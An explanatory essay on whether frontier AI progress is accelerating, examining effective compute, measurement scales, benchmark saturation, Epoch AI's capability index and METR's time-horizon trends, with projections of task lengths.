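# Is AI progress accelerating, and what does its pace mean for estimates of risk?

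## What it means to say that AI progress is accelerating

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade, and many researchers now argue that the improvement is speeding up. Their argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. They claim that breakthroughs come often, that the pace of improvement is rising, and that because of that pace, assessments of AI's risks soon become misleading.

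Each claim needs its own evidence. For the first, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, notes that models keep outgrowing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and treats this turnover as an indirect sign of acceleration. But steady progress would have the same effect, because models that improved by equal amounts every year would outgrow benchmarks at regular intervals. Large gains in a single year don't establish acceleration either, since that requires comparing the rates of progress in at least two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), for example, cites one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, but these figures give only one rate for each benchmark.

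The most prominent support for the second claim came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

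The same investigation bears on the third claim. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared its findings with the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and judged that the public report understated the acceleration then under way. The third claim could hold even if the second failed, since fast progress at a constant rate also makes an assessment outdated. If progress is accelerating, though, an assessor who extrapolates last year's pace will also schedule the next review too late. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that acceleration might justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because the dangers from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons would also grow faster.

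### Four meanings of "accelerating"

Strictly speaking, acceleration means that the rate of improvement on a stated measure is rising. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, to mean at least four things. The numbers in the tables below are invented.

Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period.

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
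| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The gains grow every year, and from the second year on, each is larger than all the earlier gains combined. People experience this as a surge. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* compares the experience to the COVID pandemic, when doubling seemed to make no difference for weeks and then seemed to change everything. But the doubling time in the table stays constant, so someone who knows it can forecast year 10 as easily as year 5.

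A single step up in the growth rate is a different event.

| Year | Level | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 256 | 4 |

Here the doubling time falls from twelve months to six after year 2 and stays there. A new training method or a one-off shift of resources could cause this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, models acceleration this way, as a line whose slope doubles at a single break. Forecasts that assume the old rate fail after the break, but forecasters can predict progress again once they have learned the new rate.

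If the growth rate keeps rising, there is no new rate to learn.

| Year | Level | Growth factor | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 24 | 4 | 6 months |
| 4 | 120 | 5 | 5.2 months |

Economists and forecasters call this superexponential growth. It need not involve AI doing AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the common argument that once a model has the planning and error-correction skills for work that takes several weeks, it should need little more skill for work that takes several months. The length of task that models can complete would then grow by larger and larger factors, even if researchers improved the underlying skills no faster than before.

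The last meaning is a self-sustaining feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and so yields better AI sooner. In the next table, research speed rises in proportion to the level of AI, while each doubling of that level takes 50% more work than the one before.

| Level of AI | Research speed | Work needed for the next doubling (months at the original speed) | Months it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
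| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 27 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 40.5 | 5.1 |

The doublings come faster because speed grows more than difficulty does. Had the work also doubled at each step, every doubling would have taken twelve months, and the outcome would have been steady exponential growth with AI doing more and more of the research. Had the work tripled, progress would have slowed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility about real laboratories: growing automation may simply be what it takes to keep up the present pace. The safety worry about the loop is a matter of time. Each round, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, puts it, leaves less time to verify a new model before it helps to build its successor. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which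 then do the same.)

A feedback loop is a cause, whereas the other three meanings describe the shape of a curve. METR found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, which looks like a step up. Its view that AI produced most of that increase is a claim about the cause. One year at the higher rate is not enough to tell whether the rate will keep rising.

### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

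Much of the argument turns on what goes into a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer spends on training it. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. On the definition that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, adopt, one algorithm is twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. Effective compute combines the two:

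effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations in the base year, when efficiency is defined as 1. A year later, it uses three times as many operations, and its methods need only a third of the compute for any given result. Effective compute is then 3 × 10^25 × 3, or 9 × 10^25, so the developer gets the result that base-year methods would have needed nine times the original compute to achieve. If both trends continue for another year, effective compute reaches 81 × 10^25.

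Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the pace through better methods alone requires algorithmic progress to run at three times its old rate. When training compute and efficiency each triple every year, the total grows 9-fold. Twice that pace means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold a year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026) makes the same point in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and puts the required speed-up at roughly 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

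Ho and colleagues estimated the algorithmic factor from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the amount of training data. They let the "effective" amount of each grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the actual amount stayed the same. The best fit to the data implied that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their main equation assumes a constant rate, so the result is an average for the period and is not enough to determine whether algorithmic progress sped up.

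Growth was already this fast in the 2010s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which used an early version of the concept of effective compute, estimated that the amount available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018.

A weakness of the product formula is that it treats the two factors as separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some important innovations save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the apparent improvement in methods depends on ever larger compute budgets. If growth in compute stalled, some of the algorithmic gains would stall too. The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison.

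The estimates of Ho and colleagues also leave out some of what developers do to improve a model. They cover pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are language models trained in this way to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. They break a problem into steps, detect errors and try again, which uses more computation for each answer.

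The arrival of reasoning models is the leading candidate for a step up in the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. But heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and visible chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects.

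Such a step might not last. A developer that moves RL from 1% to 10% of its compute gives RL ten times the resources without a larger budget, but once RL has 50%, reallocation can at most double them. In early 2026 *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted on these grounds that growth in the length of tasks models can complete would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of spending. METR's finding at Anthropic is evidence against such a slowdown up to October 2026, though it concerns a single company and a different measure.

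### Why the unit matters

Showing that AI progress has sped up requires a score on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Such a score is called an interval scale. This is a stricter requirement than for ranking models, where a score only has to put them in the right order. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI's general ability has qualified as an interval scale.

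The difficulty is easy to reproduce by expressing the results of five successive models, released a year apart, on two scales, where each extra point on the first corresponds to a doubling on the second.

| Model | Score in points | Gain | Task length in minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | | 10 | |
| B | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 80 | 40 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 160 | 80 |

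Both scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is constant when measured in points and accelerates when measured in minutes. On a third scale, it could slow down. On a typical test with a maximum score of 100%, for example, equal steps in ability might produce scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95%, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Any rescaling that gives better models higher scores keeps them in the same order, so the order can't be used to determine which scale is right.

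METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Lewis notes that it was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, this one update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Epoch AI instead analyses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in its charts already represents exponential growth in minutes, and an exponential curve would mean that the logarithm itself grows exponentially.

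Raw benchmark scores have a simpler version of this problem, because the same gain can have different causes. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* considers a jump of 60 in the number of problems solved on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. The jump might reflect faster progress in mathematics, or the model might have learned one skill that 60 similar problems happened to require.

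A sudden break in a trend is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual bend. If the slope of a series doubles at some date, it also doubles at that date on every smooth rescaling, because the rescaling stretches the scale equally just before and just after the break. This argument is weaker in practice because new models arrive months apart, so nobody observes the slope at the moment of the break. The scale itself may also change abruptly at the level where a test passes from easy tasks to harder ones that separate models more sharply. Lewis suspects that such a change is behind the apparent speed-up of 2024.

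The usual reply to the objection is that some units have a meaning outside the test. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* questions scores but raises fewer doubts about time horizons, trials of how much faster people work with AI, and the profits that AI agents earn. People already count and add up hours of skilled labour, dollars of cost and units of compute saved. An error in calibrating these units may also do little harm. Lewis reports that METR's engineers completed some tasks about ten times as fast as the people whose working times METR had used as a baseline. If that ratio held for every task, all the horizons would shrink tenfold, but their doubling time would not change.

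Lewis accepts that these units are real but doubts that they measure capability. The time a person needs for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady gain in skill would look like exponential growth in hours. Ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable. He considers money the best of these units because a price at least reflects what an improvement is worth to someone, but prices and employment respond late to AI progress and also change for many other reasons.

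The objection is therefore strong when "AI is accelerating" refers to general ability, but much weaker when it refers to one named quantity. Estimates of risk can often rely on the narrower claim. To gauge the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Lewis suggests looking at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and published software vulnerabilities, among other indicators. Each is an imperfect guide, but a rise in the growth rate of recorded incidents would matter to a defender however general intelligence is measured.

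## How often records fall and new results arrive

The simplest evidence for acceleration is a count of events, such as how often a new model takes the lead or a benchmark becomes too easy. Counting records avoids having to choose a unit of progress, because the number of records is the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. But a count ignores the size of each step, so twelve small records in a year can add up to less progress than two large ones.

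### How long hard benchmarks last

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, lasted about fourteen months. Some of its problems would take an expert weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put GPT-5.4 Pro at 38% in the first half of 2026. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% for its new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

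These scores don't all come from the same test. Epoch AI found errors in many of the problems and released a second version in June 2026, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong. If that was true of all 19, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original test.

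Scores on a bounded test rise slowly near zero and near the maximum, and fastest in between. On a logistic curve, the usual formula for this S-shape, equal steps in ability would take a model from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and then 98%. A score can therefore jump from 12% to 88% without any acceleration in ability.

That explains many large gains, but it doesn't fully explain the one on Tier 4. On the same curve, the climb from 38 to 98% requires about three times as large an increase in ability as the climb from 13 to 38%, and each took roughly half a year. Even if no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems, the ratio would still be about two. This is only a weak hint of acceleration, because it rests on three models and assumes that the logistic curve is the right scale. Near the top of that curve, one more wrong answer among 43 problems would also change the estimate noticeably.

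Developers may also train their models to do well on tests they know. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20, which Epoch AI had held back. The difference was not statistically significant, and direct access does not seem to have inflated the model's score. Practice on similar problems could still have inflated it, but this comparison would not reveal that because such practice would have helped with both groups.

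AI models went from scoring below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to a near-perfect score in about five months. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched the benchmark in March 2026, a year after ARC-AGI-2. Each task is a small game without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored below 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9%.

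Astra achieved this with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, Astra scored 62.7%. The other harness, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The gap was larger when ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", with scores of 96.7% on Provider Adapter and 35.2% on Standard. OpenAI had found in July that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

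Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. TNW had published this comparison too, and its *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%. A gain of 55 points under the same conditions is still very large, and ARC Prize called it a "step-function change". Its researchers had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, but Astra with Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. They also cautioned that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

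Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer. Its organisers released it in January 2025 with 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presented it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 55.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 2,158 text-only questions. In September 2026 the organisers introduced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the later Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%.

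The exam has remained difficult partly because it contains errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct in their original form, and repaired another 1,143. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. The selection process probably contributed to the errors. The organisers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time failed, which guaranteed a low starting score. This also favoured questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

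The lifetimes of these three tests don't form a trend, and the oldest is the one that still separates the best models. A benchmark's lifetime depends on how far beyond existing models its designers aim, as well as on how fast models improve. Shorter lifetimes would therefore be evidence of acceleration only if each new test started equally far ahead of the models available at the time. The dates do show that a test can stop being useful in less than a year and a half, even when experts designed it to be extremely hard.

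### Turnover of the leading model

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

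Turnover can rise this much without any change in the pace of progress. Suppose one company raises the top score by 12 points once a year. Three rivals then join it, each of the four companies releases three models a year, and each model beats the previous leader by one point. The lead now changes twelve times a year, but the top score still rises by 12 points. The real index has moved at least partly in this direction. The Decoder describes the recent steps as faster but smaller and the competition as much fiercer.

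Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 twelve days later. Carbon had scored 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is a large increase in twelve days, but the two companies had been developing their models in parallel for much longer.

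On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and 5.2 points higher than the original GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's own figures as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If both figures use the same measure, the original GPT-6 Astra outscored Fable 5.2 by 0.3 points, so Fable 5.2 had never held the record on that test.

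Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked the models in yet another order. In the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A 25-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was level with Fable 5.2. These votes are a poor guide to the limits of what models can do, because the newest models may differ little on the questions people usually ask. Similarly, thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, and that its advantage lies in long and difficult tasks.

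More tests also produce more records. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI added nine benchmarks to those it tracks, and another 13 by early July. Each one gives some model another chance to come first, so a count of records over time means little unless the set of tests stays fixed. Companies can also choose their tests. In Anthropic's launch comparison, one of its two new models led on 13 of 15 lines, but Franzen points out that several lines had no score for Carbon.

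Counting records can also understate progress. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A model that only matched the old score at that cost would have been an important advance, but it would not have set a record.

How often the lead changes hands is better evidence about competition than about acceleration. If one model leads for a year, its developer may have that long to study a new dangerous ability before rivals have it. If leads last only a few weeks, rivals are likely to reach a similar general level soon, even if the frontier advances no faster than before.

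### Open problems in mathematics and physics

Some results from 2026 don't depend on a benchmark. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic claimed in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

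These are company announcements, and the claims are of different kinds. Formalising a proof means translating it into a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, so the achievement here was completing a very large translation quickly. A formal proof of a new theorem is stronger evidence of discovery, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Researchers at Google, a competitor of OpenAI, accept one such claim by OpenAI. Their paper *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) refers to "formally verified progress" on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but does not call the problem solved.

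A smaller result has been independently confirmed. *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, from the research digest AI Paper Delta, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from Epoch AI's collection of open questions and that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed it, validated the solution. Three other model configurations, including ones from Anthropic and Google, then solved the same problem once they had a common set of supporting tools. Several companies' models were already close to solving the problem when the first solution made the news.

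A list of successes like these leaves out failures, so we can't use it to calculate how often models succeed. It also grows when companies attempt more problems or spend more on each. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to correct for this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open. He chose 68 of these for their mathematical interest and difficulty, and the two researchers gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

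GPT-6 Astra solved two of the unsolved problems Bloom selected, or 3%. The same model had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the answers were already known. The low score partly reflects the selection, since Bloom looked for difficult problems and excluded any that AI or people had already solved. A larger budget might have raised the score.

A list of firsts also leaves out reliability. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across groups of four related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%.

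Even one confirmed solution to an open problem shows that a model can contribute something mathematicians did not know, which a high score on questions with known answers cannot show. But one solution doesn't show how quickly models are improving. To measure that, researchers would have to run successive models on the same open problems with the same budget, and the Erdős benchmark has so far provided only the first set of results.

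## Tests for a change of pace in capability scores and task lengths

A count of records leaves out how far each new leader outperformed the one before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon include this information and cover several years of models. Progress on both sped up in 2024, but it is much harder to establish whether it has kept accelerating since then.

### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

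Benchmarks saturate so quickly that a model from 2023 and one from 2026 share few tests that can tell them apart. Epoch AI compares such models through the models and tests in between. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same scale as the ECI. Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

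σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals the difficulty of the question, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, it is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for one two units above. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until the predictions match the actual answers as closely as possible. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, with a benchmark score in place of the probability.

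Suppose an old model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and both tests have a discrimination of 1. The model is then two units above the easy test and two units below the hard one, so the tests are four units apart. If a new model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, it is level with that test and two units above the old model. It would probably score 98% on the easy test, which it doesn't need to take.

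The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Equal steps in points are equal steps in the formula, but not necessarily in intelligence or usefulness. The scores are also less certain for older models. In Epoch AI's latest table, the 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is equivalent to about eight months of recent progress.

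### A steeper line after 2024

Epoch AI tested for a change of pace with a piecewise regression, which fitted two straight lines to the record scores, joined at the date that gave the best match. It found a break in April 2024, after which progress was about 90% faster, rising from about 8 points a year to 15. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

The size of the acceleration depends partly on how slow the earlier period was. In Epoch AI's latest table, GPT-4 set a record of 126.2 in March 2023, and the record rose to 127.6 by April 2024, a rate of just over one point a year. The estimate of 8 points a year for the earlier period therefore averages a fast rise up to GPT-4 with a long lull afterward. Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but it warns against relying much on scores from before 2023. A series that began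 with GPT-4 would show an acceleration much larger than 90%.

The estimated date of the break is also less precise than it looks. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after that date. The fit uses two connected lines, which cannot reproduce a sudden jump, so a jump in September could shift the estimated break back to the spring.

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, with eight candidate curves.

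| Curve | What happens to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | It is constant within each group, and reasoning models may start higher |
| A line with at most one break | It changes once, if at all |
| A line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
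| Power law | It keeps rising, at a rate that depends on the exponent |
| Exponential | It grows by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | It rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the AI models released up to a cutoff date and used it to predict the scores of later ones, mainly over the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between records so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

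The separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved faster. Because the time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, two straight lines mean that each group has its own constant doubling time.

This result supports a single step up in the pace. If the pace had kept rising, the quadratic, exponential or hyperbolic curve should have predicted better than two straight lines. But the test can't rule out a continuing rise, because on each measure several curves with a rising pace did almost as well. The two lines also had the benefit of hindsight, since Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the others when it already knew that this difference had mattered.

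The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions, so the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) did not carry over. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

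Data from the following months fit the step better than a continuing rise in pace. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record ECI score had grown linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Based on the scores in its table, the record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 14.9 between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Given the uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone, the second rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19, so the data don't rule out a moderate speedup or slowdown. The series also ends before GPT-6 Astra.

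### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a goal that a program can check. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt each task as fast as they can, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR usually uses an expert's estimate.

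Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, with a formula that METR (2026) explains in an analysis of the method's assumptions:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. For each model, the fit yields h, the model's 50% time horizon, and β, which measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

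The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Despite this gap, the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, according to METR.

In the last step, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight trend line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

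A two-hour horizon means that a model can complete tasks that would take a person about two hours, not, as people often assume, that it can work alone for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. The person used for comparison is closer to a newly hired freelancer than to an employee who already knows the project. The model also does not have an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

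### Doubling times by starting date

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend in task lengths. The doubling time is much shorter when the series starts later.

| Starting date | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
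| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The longer periods also include the recent models, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than the first row suggests. But the bottom row starts at a point that favours a finding of fast growth. In METR's January data, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour, a doubling about every 80 days. In the nine months after that, the record rose to 5 hours 20 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling about every 110 days. These doubling times are my estimates from only three models, each with a wide margin of error, but they fit a fast jump followed by slower growth better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

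The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days without any new models.

In March, METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its software because it had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but hardly changed the long-run trend. Poleg, who charts METR's results with data up to April 2026, estimates that the horizon doubled about every 188 days over the whole period and every 129 days since 2023.

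Other reasonable choices have larger effects. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks in AI research, on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. The estimate can also fall when a model improves. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

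Errors of this size have little effect on a six-year trend but a large effect on a one-year trend. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year. If the last model's horizon is really 40% lower than METR's estimate, it doubled only about 2.3 times that year, and the doubling time was 5.3 months. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the related objection that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though the second model was obviously better. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty in comparing them, because both models took the same tasks and an unrepresentative task affects both. Still, METR's data can't show whether the pace changed from one half-year to the next.

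### What a shorter doubling time implies

Whether task length doubles every seven months or every four soon matters more than an error in the starting point. Starting from the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, task length would reach about 39 hours by February 2027 at the slower rate and 96 hours at the faster one.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
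| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| February 2027 | 39 hours | 96 hours |
| February 2028 | 129 hours | 768 hours |
| February 2029 | 424 hours | 6,144 hours |

The horizons in the last row equal about eleven weeks and three years of working time. The horizon would reach one working month, or 160 hours, in April 2028 at the slower rate and in May 2027 at the faster one. Starting from the lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes would delay these dates by only five and three months, respectively.

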